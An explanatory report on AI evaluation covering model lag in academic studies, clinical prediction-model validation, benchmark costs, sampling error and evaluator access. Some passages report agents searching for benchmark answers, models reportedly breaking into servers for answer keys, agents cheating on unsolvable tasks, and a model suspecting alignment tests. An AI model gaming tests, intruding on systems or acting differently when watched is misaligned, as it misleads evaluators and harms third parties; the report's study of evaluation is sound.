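Vague model names add another uncertainty. In 1,897 papers the main model is named only as "ChatGPT", which the survey treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. Gringras and Salahshoor checked 189 of these papers whose full text names a specific OpenAI model. The assumed model gave too large a gap in 119 of them and the right gap in the other 70. Using the named models for those papers left the overall median gap unchanged, but most of the 1,897 papers have no such correction. If every bare "ChatGPT" meant the strongest model then available in ChatGPT, the median would drop to 2.21. That assumption is too extreme, because many researchers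 used the free version. A less extreme rule that accounts for the date gives 9.01.

The median gap was almost certain to be positive, since a tested model can hardly be better than the best one available. The growth in the gap is more informative, and it remains positive under every assumed delay and on two other scales of model ability. The survey is therefore good evidence that academic testing is falling further behind, but 10.45 points is probably higher than the typical gap on the day of the test.

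### Slow publication, cheap models and old choices

Review delays publication, so a paper is older when it reaches readers. According to the survey's sources, the median time from submission to publication is 97 days in scientific reasoning, 189 in medicine and 231 in education. In principle, the 10.45-point gap does not include this delay, because it is measured on the day of the test.

Part of the gap on the test day comes from choosing a weaker model when a stronger one from the same family is already out. Gringras and Salahshoor found this in 4,014 papers, with a median difference of 12.63 points. But 2,588 of those papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, and correcting GPT-4's release date by one day lowers the median to 8.54. Budgets may be one cause, because stronger models usually cost more to test and a group that can't pay for API access may have to use whatever is free. The survey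 has no data on budgets, however, and does not estimate how much each cause contributes.

In a second survey, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) try to separate the effect of slow research from that of model choice. They collected 11,628 records from the medical database PubMed and measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in each study to the study's publication. The average rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in the second quarter of 2026, or from about four months to eighteen. Some increase was inevitable, because a family with no new versions gets one quarter older every quarter. Had researchers kept using the same mix of families as in 2023, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters.

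Randomised trials, which assign people to groups by chance and provide the strongest evidence about treatment, were among the most out of date. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Of the trials that named a model, 62% used a discontinued model family. Among studies of families that were still getting new versions, trials were no further behind than other studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the choice of model, rather than the length of the research, causes the lag.

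That conclusion seems too strong. The choice of model clearly matters, but these data can't rule out slow research as a cause. A trial that begins with a current model and takes two years may end up in the discontinued group because of that delay, so comparing only studies of active families removes much of the delay that the comparison was meant to detect. The main measure also apparently dates an active family by a recent version, so a trial of an early GPT-4 can look nearly up to date. The active group also contains only 22 trials.

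Individual papers show that long delays are avoidable, at least for exam-style tests. *Large Language Models Evaluation of Medical Licensing Examination* (Lian, Luo and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for GPT-4, GPT-4o and ERNIE Bot 4.0 on a Chinese exam from 2023. *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination* (da Silva, Roeder and colleagues, 2026), published four months later, covers nine frontier models and a specialised Brazilian system.

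### When an older model is the right one to test

Testing an older model is sensible if people still use it. A hospital may have approved one version and built its procedures around it. Many people use free or cheap models, and older open-weight models still lead in downloads. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to repeat their analysis with a cheaper comparison model, the best one within ten times the price of a basic model, but they lacked the historical prices, so their survey can't separate studies of obsolete models from studies of affordable ones.

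Doctors may also learn little about the product on their screen from tests of the best general model. In *Medicine*, an article for the German technology site heise, Dennstädt describes a comparison in which leading general models did better than OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, specialised tools of a kind that many doctors use. A study limited to frontier models would have missed the tools' weaker performance.

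Using an old model becomes a problem when the paper presents its results as facts about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts do this, and the practice is becoming more common. The estimate depends on human judgement. One coder's labels alone would give 50.2%, and the other's would give 58.6%. Papers also often omit details that would help a reader. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, which lets the model work through a problem before answering, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts state whether it was on.

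Papers with negative conclusions about AI did not test models significantly further behind than papers with positive ones, even though old models might make AI look worse than it is. The survey did not rerun any of the studies, so it can't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model.

Gringras and Salahshoor want authors to state the exact model version, the reasoning setting and the kind of model their claims cover, which would take about two sentences. Readers could then tell which system the results describe, though the research would be no faster. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers commit to the newest model available when they register a trial, or treat the model as a replaceable part of the system under study. The second option might keep a long trial current, but if the model changes partway through, the results no longer describe a single version.

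### Medical models that nobody else has tested

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient, such as age and blood pressure, to estimate the chance of a disease or outcome. Most are far simpler than language models, and some fit on a single page. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, distinguish two ways of checking them. Internal validation uses the same patient population that the developers used to build the model, while external validation uses new patients from another place or time. The developers can do external validation themselves, so it is not necessarily independent.

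Arshi, Wynants and colleagues (2025), in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*, estimated how many papers have introduced such models. Their search found 5.7 million publications from 1995 to 2020. In a random sample of 10,660, they found 222 that developed a model, from which they estimated a total of about 148,000 papers (95% confidence interval 125,000 to 170,000). Extrapolating the trend to 1950 through 2024 gives 248,431. Both totals count papers, some of which contain several models.

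The same sample suggests that about 36,000 papers reported an external validation between 1995 and 2020, or one for every four papers that developed a model. A few popular models account for many of these validations, so the ratio doesn't mean that a quarter of the models have passed an outside test. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a review of 77 models, found the same concentration in its field and found no study of whether using a model improved care.

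Studies that follow particular models find low rates of external validation. Arshi and colleagues cite a study of 127 models from before 2010, which had a 16% chance of being externally validated within five years. *Prognostic Models for Predicting Overall Survival in Patients with Primary Gastric Cancer*, a 2019 review, found that 20 of 101 models had been externally validated. Of the 32 validations of those 20 models, 22 appeared in the same study that introduced the model, so even this low rate overstates how many models outsiders checked.

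The share of models with external validation also depends on how broadly a review defines the term. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of seven models for an infection in dialysis patients, puts the share at 14% under a narrower definition and 43% under a broader one.

Many of these models have no users, so leaving them untested does little harm, but it is more worrying when hospitals use a model without an outside check. In *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use and found external validation for only 27%.

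Outsiders often can't test a published model. In Arshi and colleagues' sample, two-thirds of the papers on regression models did not present the final model. *Bronchopulmonary dysplasia prediction models* (2023) set out to test 53 models that predict a lung disease in premature babies, using its own patient data, but was able to test only six.

The methods guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (2024) criticises journals that refuse to publish a new model without external validation. This requirement may lead researchers to run a small or unrepresentative test. Immediate external validation may be unnecessary if the original dataset was large and representative and the internal checks were sound.

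When outsiders test a model, its performance usually drops somewhat. A common measure is the c statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who has the outcome than to one who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In the gastric cancer review, the median drop from the original data to new data was 0.029, but one model's score fell by 0.290. The median is only partly reassuring, because most of those validations came from the developers' own studies. Also, 24 of the 32 validations did not check calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs, so they could miss a model that ranks patients correctly but overstates everyone's risk.

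### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model was already in wide use when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent validation in 2021. They found an area under the curve of only 0.63 (for a yes-or-no outcome, this is the same as the c statistic). Several other health systems also got poor results.

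Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The second version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and the first between 0.65 and 0.84. Epic had told the researchers that its own tests of the second version gave 0.83 to 0.86, which the outside test broadly confirmed.

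It also gave details that a single performance score can't. With the alarm set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. Wong and colleagues recommend that each hospital run its own check.

The choice of method can change an evaluation's result even on the same data. The sepsis model updates its prediction every 15 minutes, but evaluators often use only the highest one before sepsis begins. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated 0.86 for the second version this way, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction. The lower number is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide about each alert.

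The first version stayed in use despite its poor results. In August 2025, according to Epic, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used it and 95 used the new version. The first external test of the new version at several health systems appeared about four years after its release. Hospitals keep such models for so long that even a late evaluation can help them decide whether to replace one.

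### What carries over to general-purpose models

*Frontier Lag* starts from published tests and measures how old the tested models were, so it leaves out models that nobody tested. The medical reviews start from models and look for tests, so they include untested models, but they mostly ignore whether a test arrived in time. Low coverage in medicine therefore doesn't show that coverage of frontier models is low, and the lag in academic papers doesn't show how quickly a government institute or a specialist company works.

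Researchers probably face similar incentives in both fields. Arshi and colleagues suggest that funders' preference for novelty discourages work on existing models. Researchers who repeat someone else's test of a language model face the same difficulty. Attention also concentrates on a few well-known models in both fields, and an incomplete report can make a careful test impossible to repeat.

A prediction model may be impossible to test if the paper omits its formula, whereas anyone with an account can send questions to a closed language model. But a hospital that runs the Epic model can compare the warnings with its own patients' records, which eventually show who developed sepsis. Many uses of a general-purpose model have no such record of right answers, so evaluators have to create their own tasks and scoring rules.

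The medical practice of local testing also suits general-purpose models. The sepsis model needed different settings at different hospitals even though it performed one narrow task. A general-purpose model is used for many tasks, and each customer adds its own instructions, data and tools. A good result from a national institute or a university can help a customer choose a model, but it can't replace a test of the system the customer has set up.

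## Measured costs of testing a model

The survey of academic papers had no data on budgets, but other sources give testing costs. Running one model once through one benchmark can cost less than $5 or nearly $10,000, and much of the difference comes from the evaluator's choices.

The bill for an evaluation has these parts:

cost = (tasks × repeats × tokens per task × price per token) + tools and machines + human experts + grading + building the test

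A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Developers charge one price for input tokens, which the model reads, and a higher one for output tokens, which it writes. In an agentic benchmark, the model reads far more than it writes because it rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that this model read 28.3 billion tokens and wrote 275 million in the nine evaluations in the company's Intelligence Index.

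Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.20 per million for cache reads, which are input that Anthropic's servers have kept from an earlier step. At those prices, the output cost $11,000. The input would cost $226,400 at the full price, or $5,660 if all of it came from the cache. The total was therefore between about $17,000 and $237,000, and probably much closer to the lower figure, since most of what an agent reads is repeated from earlier steps.

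Evaluators also choose the model's effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote eleven times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, and scored 66 instead of 58. Going from a score of 65 to 66 raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. METR (2026) describes two consistent ways to handle this. An evaluator can increase spending until the score stops rising, or set a target score and report the least spending that reaches it. The first method doesn't work if the score never levels off, and the second gives no number for a model that never reaches the target. The first seems more useful for testing a dangerous ability, because a determined attacker may spend more than a typical customer.

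The other parts of the formula can cost more than the tokens. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) breaks down the cost of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. The runs cost about $8,000 with OpenAI's o1, and grading by a small model adds $1,320. Grading with o1 instead would cost about $16,600. In MLE-bench, where agents train models for 75 data science competitions, renting graphics chips accounts for $2,700 of the total of about $5,500.

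Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that, before they wrote common software for the job, setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week of staff time. Running the tasks one after another could take weeks more. Their software spreads the tasks over hundreds of rented machines and finishes in hours.

### A budget for one model, then for ten

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent agentic benchmark with unusually full cost data. It tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer by looking at screenshots, in 305 tasks that often involve several programs. Testing GPT-5.6 Sol cost $9.56 per task. *OSWorld-Pro* did not test Claude Fable 5.2, so the second column below uses that model's average cost on the Artificial Analysis index, $26.54 per task, which is only a rough guide because the index uses different tasks. The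 wages, the machine price and the running time are assumptions.

| Part | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 305 tasks, three runs each | $8,747 | $24,284 |
| Grading by an AI model, $250 per pass | $750 | $750 |
| Virtual machines, 45 minutes per run at $0.50 an hour | $343 | $343 |
| One week of an engineer's time | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| People checking 20 runs step by step, 10 hours each at $50 an hour | $10,000 | $10,000 |
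| Total | $23,840 | $39,377 |

Staff time makes up 59% of the first total and 36% of the second. The ten hours per run are realistic, since Wang and colleagues' annotators needed 5 to 20 hours for each task. The budget excludes the cost of building the test, which the chip company NVIDIA, where the researchers work, has already paid.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects prices for a larger programme from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that records the cost of running models through the same agent software on five benchmarks. Each price is for one pass.

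| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude 5 | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multimodal | $641 | $1,453 | $2,270 | 517 |
| SWE-bench Verified | $935 | $760 | $715 | 500 |
| SWT-bench | $810 | $460 | $735 | 500 |
| GAIA | $297 | $122 | $1,305 | 165 |
| Commit0 | $64 | $300 | $674 | 54 |
| All five | $2,747 | $3,095 | $5,699 | 1,736 |

Running all five benchmarks once costs an average of $3,847 per model. At that average, testing ten models would cost $38,470 for one pass and $115,410 for three. Setting up the five benchmarks would add $20,000 if each took a person-week. Choosing cheaper models would lower the total considerably, though no model in the table is the cheapest on every benchmark.

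The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a programme of similar size, had a similar total cost. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 single-task runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or $1.84 per run. Ndzomga's *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) later put the cost of 242 passes through single benchmarks at about $46,000, or $190 each. Ndzomga counted the leaderboard's own runs, including some newer ones, and is a co-author of the HAL paper, so the second figure is not the independent reproduction that Hugging Face calls it.

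### Cheap tests

Many useful tests cost far less than these. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 tasks in simulated business software. One pass cost $191 with Claude Opus 5, $16.12 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored highest, and $4.77 with GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol. These prices exclude the simulator and the AI grader. On OSWorld-Pro, Luna completed 74.4% of tasks at $0.51 each, while Sol completed 74.8% at $9.56. Some tests of dangerous abilities are also cheap. UK AISI reported a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network.

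High bills sometimes result from a poor choice of scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one combination of model and scaffold in HAL cost $1,577 and scored 40%, while another cost $171 and scored 42%. Kapoor and colleagues also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

Hugging Face argues that academic groups and government institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. That is plausible for PaperBench, or for repeated tests of the most expensive models. But a group with $5,000 can run dozens of smaller agentic tests, and a week of an engineer's time will often cost it more than the tokens.

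### Why the bill has not fallen

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the price of running a benchmark changed over time for models with the same score. It combines archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the token counts of tests run by Epoch AI.

Among the models that offered the best value, that price fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and by a factor of 11.7 on competition mathematics. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, is 4.7, but it rests on 13 data points and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7, which would mean the price rose, to 32.

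Over the same period, the cost of running the top-scoring model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain how this cost can rise while computing prices fall. If the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, a record score costs ten times as much as before. The exact rate is uncertain because only seven models held the record on GPQA-Diamond, and only five on each of the other two benchmarks. Across all models, the cost of a run stayed level or increased.

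The cost trend depends on what the evaluator wants to know. It costs less and less to check whether a cheap new model has the abilities that only the best models had last year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) makes this point against the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that recent training methods cause a lasting increase in running costs. But an evaluator of frontier models always needs to test the newest one at full effort, so the falling price of older abilities helps little.

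The cost of running the Artificial Analysis index has continued to rise. Testing Claude Opus 4.5 cost $1,498, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. The Decoder reports $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, and the token counts for Fable 5.2 imply at least $16,660. That is an elevenfold increase in about a year, even though Anthropic cut its token prices by a fifth between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. The figures show what it costs an outsider to keep an index current, but they don't isolate the effect of the models, because part of the increase comes from harder tests that Artificial Analysis added during that period.

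### Repeats and the margin of error

A benchmark contains a sample of the tasks that someone might give a model, so its score is an estimate. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a model succeeds on 70% of 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points. The model's success rate on similar tasks in general is probably within 4 points of its score.

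The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks. This would raise the cost of testing GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified from $760 to $3,040, and of testing Claude 5 on SWE-bench Multimodal from $2,270 to $9,080. For SWE-bench Multimodal, someone would first have to write about 1,500 new tasks.

Repeating old tasks is easier than adding new ones but doesn't always help as much. If a model always solves the same 350 of 500 tasks and fails the rest, every repeat gives 70% and the evaluator learns nothing new. If it instead has a 70% chance on every task, four runs of 500 tasks are as informative as one run of 2,000. Real models are somewhere in between. Hugging Face cites an agent that solved 60% of tasks on τ-bench, a customer service test, in a single run but only 25% in all of eight runs. With an independent 60% chance on every task,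 it would have solved fewer than 2% of them in all eight runs, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it.

The 25% figure matters to a business that needs the agent to succeed every time, and evaluators can measure it only by repeating the test. Hugging Face estimates that running all of HAL eight times would cost $320,000, compared with $40,000 for a single run. Evaluators often run fewer repeats. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a single run for each of the 220 tasks in its test of professional work.

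Small differences on leaderboards deserve little trust for the same reason. The top eight models on CRM-Agent-Bench scored between 80.7% and 83.6%, each with a standard error of about 1.6 points. Their order could easily be due to chance, although their prices differ by a factor of 40.

Some errors don't shrink with more data of any kind. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench, and repeating the tests would not have corrected that. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), a study of 29,923 HAL runs, argues that adding tasks won't always fix a leaderboard. Its data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, but many combinations are missing because agent tests are expensive. When models are tested with different scaffolds, it is hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model.

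### Replacing worn-out tests

Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, it can't measure further progress. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, Epoch AI's formula gives an expected score of 98.5% to a model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty and 99.8% to one 30 points above it. Seven faulty questions out of 500 would be enough to hide that difference. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index after the best models had mastered the old tests, and top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below. The new scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so anyone who wants an unbroken trend has to pay to test older models again.

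A benchmark also loses value when models have seen the answers. Questions can leak into training data, and agents with internet access can look for the answers during the test. Kapoor and colleagues found agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. Wang and colleagues point to a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers to get restricted information such as answer keys.

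Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put both kinds of wear into one formula for how well a question separates the best models:

value of a question = φ(difficulty − capability) × (1 − exposure)

The function φ is highest when a question's difficulty equals the capability of the best models. It falls as the question gets easier or harder, because a question that every model passes or every model fails can't distinguish between them. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that models have fully learned. As capability rises, useful questions get harder, and only rare experts can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever faster with its difficulty. They also expect too little investment, because whoever pays for a good benchmark gets only part of the benefit. A producer that captures a tenth of the benefit will stop investing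 when another dollar would still bring society ten dollars.

The evidence on cost comes from micro1, a platform that hires professionals to train and evaluate AI. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. The quarter of them with the hardest tasks and scarcest credentials earned 35% to 50% more. This supports the claim that expertise is scarce, but only weakly supports the claim that costs rise ever faster. A 50% premium is modest, and the data cover AI training and evaluation work in general, not how many hours an expert needs to write a question that the best models fail.

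The number of hours worked may affect the cost more than the hourly wage. Creating OSWorld-Pro took over 5,000 person-hours, or at least 16 per task, even though AI models drafted the tasks and split them into steps. Most of that time went into labelling what agents did at each step, partly to check whether an AI grader could be trusted. At an assumed $50 an hour, 5,000 hours would cost $250,000, enough to run GPT-5.6 Sol through the finished benchmark 86 times.

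Hacking tests can require unpublished software flaws, which are even more expensive. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular benchmark, in which models would have to exploit serious flaws of this kind. Canal said one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for them. Twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million, and a flaw loses most of its value as a test once its details become public. These figures are one company's estimate for an extreme kind of test. A frontier developer told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead, which would save the money but put real systems at risk.

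Secret questions stay useful for longer. Esposito and Zhang recommend hiding the questions in use while publishing how the benchmark's owners write, check and retire them. But other evaluators can't run a secret test themselves, so more of them have to build their own.

### Testing on fewer tasks

Evaluators can save money by running only the most informative tasks. This works very well for benchmarks in which a model only answers questions. Hugging Face describes a method that cut MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Researchers found that Stanford's HELM benchmark could produce nearly the same ranking with a hundredth or less of the computing.

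Agentic benchmarks allow smaller savings. Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This leaves out tasks that almost every agent passes or fails, which add cost but hardly affect the ranking. The filter cuts the number of tasks by a factor of 2 to 3.5 and largely preserves the ranking, even for newer models and other scaffolds. It would reduce the ten-model budget from $38,470 to between about $11,000 and $19,000 if the remaining tasks cost as much as those removed.

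The reduced test is good for ranking models but not for measuring how much a model can do. It leaves out the easy tasks and the hardest ones, so a score of 50% on the subset could correspond to a quite different score on the full benchmark. The filter also depends on how past agents performed, so it drops any task that no earlier model could solve, although a first success on such a task may be what a safety evaluator is looking for.

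### Stopping runs early

Shi and colleagues keep all the tasks but cut some runs short. Their system, EarlyEval, learns from finished runs by other agents on the same benchmark. It divides each run into partial records, from the first step onwards, and labels each record with the run's final result. It uses these records to train two predictors, one for success and one for failure. The predictors use signs such as repeated actions, error messages, the time of the first edit and, where a reference solution exists, how closely the agent's work resembles it. During a new test, EarlyEval checks both predictions after every step. If either reaches a set confidence level, EarlyEval stops the run and records the predicted result.

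To test this, Shi and colleagues trained the predictors on all agents but one and then applied them to the one left out. On SWE-bench Verified, with a 95% confidence threshold, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early, and 95% of its predictions were right. It saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, which would cut roughly $230 from GPT-5.5's $760 cost. Agents' scores changed by 1.1 points on average, and their ranking hardly changed. Lowering the threshold to 75% saved more than two-thirds of the tokens but changed scores by 4.1 points.

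Those savings are less impressive when compared with skipping tasks at random, a simpler method that the paper doesn't test. Skipping 150 of the 500 tasks would save 30% of the cost. At a success rate of 70%, the score would differ from the full result by about 1.1 points on average, the same as with EarlyEval. Early stopping probably has a clearer advantage on small benchmarks such as Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks, because random skipping causes larger errors there.

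The method's errors can also be uneven. On TerminalBench, one combination of scaffold and model lost 4.6 points. When the predictors had not been trained on an agent's scaffold, 31% of the successes they predicted at the recommended setting were failures. More runs would not average out a bias against a particular agent. Shi and colleagues recommend their method for developers who test an agent repeatedly while improving it, but advise running every task to the end for published scores. The method can't help with a new benchmark, because there are no finished runs to learn from.

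### Rare dangerous behaviour

Both methods try to preserve the average score, which a rare dangerous act barely affects. If a model does something seriously harmful in one run out of 1,000, a single pass through OSWorld-Pro's 305 tasks has a 26% chance of revealing it. A pass through 87 tasks, the smallest subset that Ndzomga's filter would leave, has an 8% chance. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs, which would cost roughly $29,000 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures assume the behaviour is equally likely in every task. If only one kind of task triggers it, a subset without that kind will never reveal it.

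Early stopping has a different weakness, because it cuts off the ends of runs. In an example from Shi and colleagues, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and continued until step 45. Stopping at step 23 would record the right result but miss anything harmful the agent did afterwards. Wang and colleagues saw Claude Opus 5 spend 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal. An agent that can't solve a task honestly may also start looking for a way to cheat, and the failure predictor could stop the run just before that happens.

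Safety evaluators can save money with less risk by sharing complete logs. Hugging Face points out that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately for almost the same runs. Reusing a log costs little, and a later evaluator can search it for behaviour the first never considered. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, and by searching them with a language model they found agents that had used the wrong credit card to book flights, which the accuracy scores didn't show. But a later evaluator has to trust whoever ran the test, and a log can't show what the model would have done with better tools or more time.

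## What evaluators and developers say about access and time

An evaluator needs access to a model to find out what it would do in a new test, since logs of old tests can't show that. Before a release, only the developer can provide this access. Evaluators say they get too little access and get it too late. Developers reply that wider access could leak secrets and takes up their staff's time.

### Three kinds of access

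*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model can be black-box, grey-box or white-box, and deeper access lets an evaluator answer questions that shallower access can't.

Evaluators with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs, but the developer can still switch off the filters around the model or supply a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse requests. If a model gives no instructions for making a nerve agent, testing the helpful-only version shows whether the model lacks the ability or was trained to refuse. A customer using the finished product usually can't tell which.

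Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal state and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. Further training can show whether someone could restore a dangerous ability that safety training had suppressed. Evaluators can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next token, which can greatly reduce the number of runs they need. With black-box access, finding a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 runs. If the model answers immediately and a single word decides the outcome, evaluators with grey-box access can read that word's probability from one query. This doesn't work for long agentic tasks, where harm may depend on hundreds of steps.

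White-box access lets an evaluator examine all of a model's internals, including its activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Evaluators need activations to investigate whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. The model's written reasoning can partly answer this, and a developer can share it without giving access to the internals. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intend). With black-box access and no reasoning, Apollo would have seen only the correct answers.

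Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says in Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that newer models may reveal less in their reasoning. Older models sometimes wrote that they recognised the person they were talking to, but newer ones no longer do. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outsiders therefore need white-box access. This access makes the question possible to study but doesn't guarantee an answer, because methods for interpreting activations are still imperfect.

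With information about the model, evaluators can answer other questions, such as whether the developer's own tests gave a different result. When METR evaluated a model for OpenAI, the company attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but METR could not check this without the full internal reports. Evaluators need several weeks to find out how much better a model does with tools built specially for it.

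The taxonomy combines model access and information into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A significant jump in ability |
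| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal reports and details of the training data | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. The levels are a proposed definition that the EU has not adopted.

### Testing windows and rate limits

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that developers were giving them far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its rate limit.

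A cap on simultaneous runs can use up a short testing window even if the evaluator has enough money. Running OSWorld-Pro's 305 tasks three times each requires 915 runs. If each run takes 45 minutes, the whole test takes less than three days with ten runs at once, but 14 days with two and 29 days with one.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the short windows and limited connections on the fact that access is voluntary. Companies choose to give access to their private models, so "you have to stay on their good side." METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that the organisation depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how it designed the project. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", which apparently let a company withdraw without a public announcement.

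The Axios article rests on a few interviews and doesn't give the number of testers who lost time or name the companies responsible. Evaluators also have an interest in asking for more access. Other evidence supports part of their complaint by showing that testing windows are short, though it doesn't show that they shrank between 2025 and 2026. Outside evaluators got one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, about a quarter of the 20 business days in the European code. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that Apollo Research, METR and CAISI lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

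### What developers disclosed

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published several developers' testing terms in its AI Safety Index in December 2025. Most details in the table come from the companies' own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access before release | Deepest access to the model | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
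| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | Helpful-only version without filters | OpenAI must approve anything based on pre-release access |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters switched off | Google's own staff write the report |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than five weeks | Helpful-only version without filters | Evaluators publish after company review and possible redaction |

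All three developers gave evaluators only what the taxonomy calls black-box access. The longer windows at Google DeepMind and xAI are hard to assess because neither company named its testers. Both companies also capped the number of queries, though the caps were higher than those for ordinary customers. OpenAI named nine organisations, and METR published its full report on GPT-5.

OpenAI gave testers early versions of GPT-5 as well as release candidates. It required the testers to sign non-disclosure agreements and kept the final say over the excerpts in its system card. Outside testing ended after the company's staff had begun using the model widely. The tests could therefore inform the public release but came too late to inform the decision to use the model internally.

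In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports explain which claim the test supports, how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's ability, and how they checked for cheating, refusals and faulty tasks. OpenAI advises evaluators on getting the best performance from its models, and asks those who test capabilities to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research access to its models' reasoning since GPT-5.

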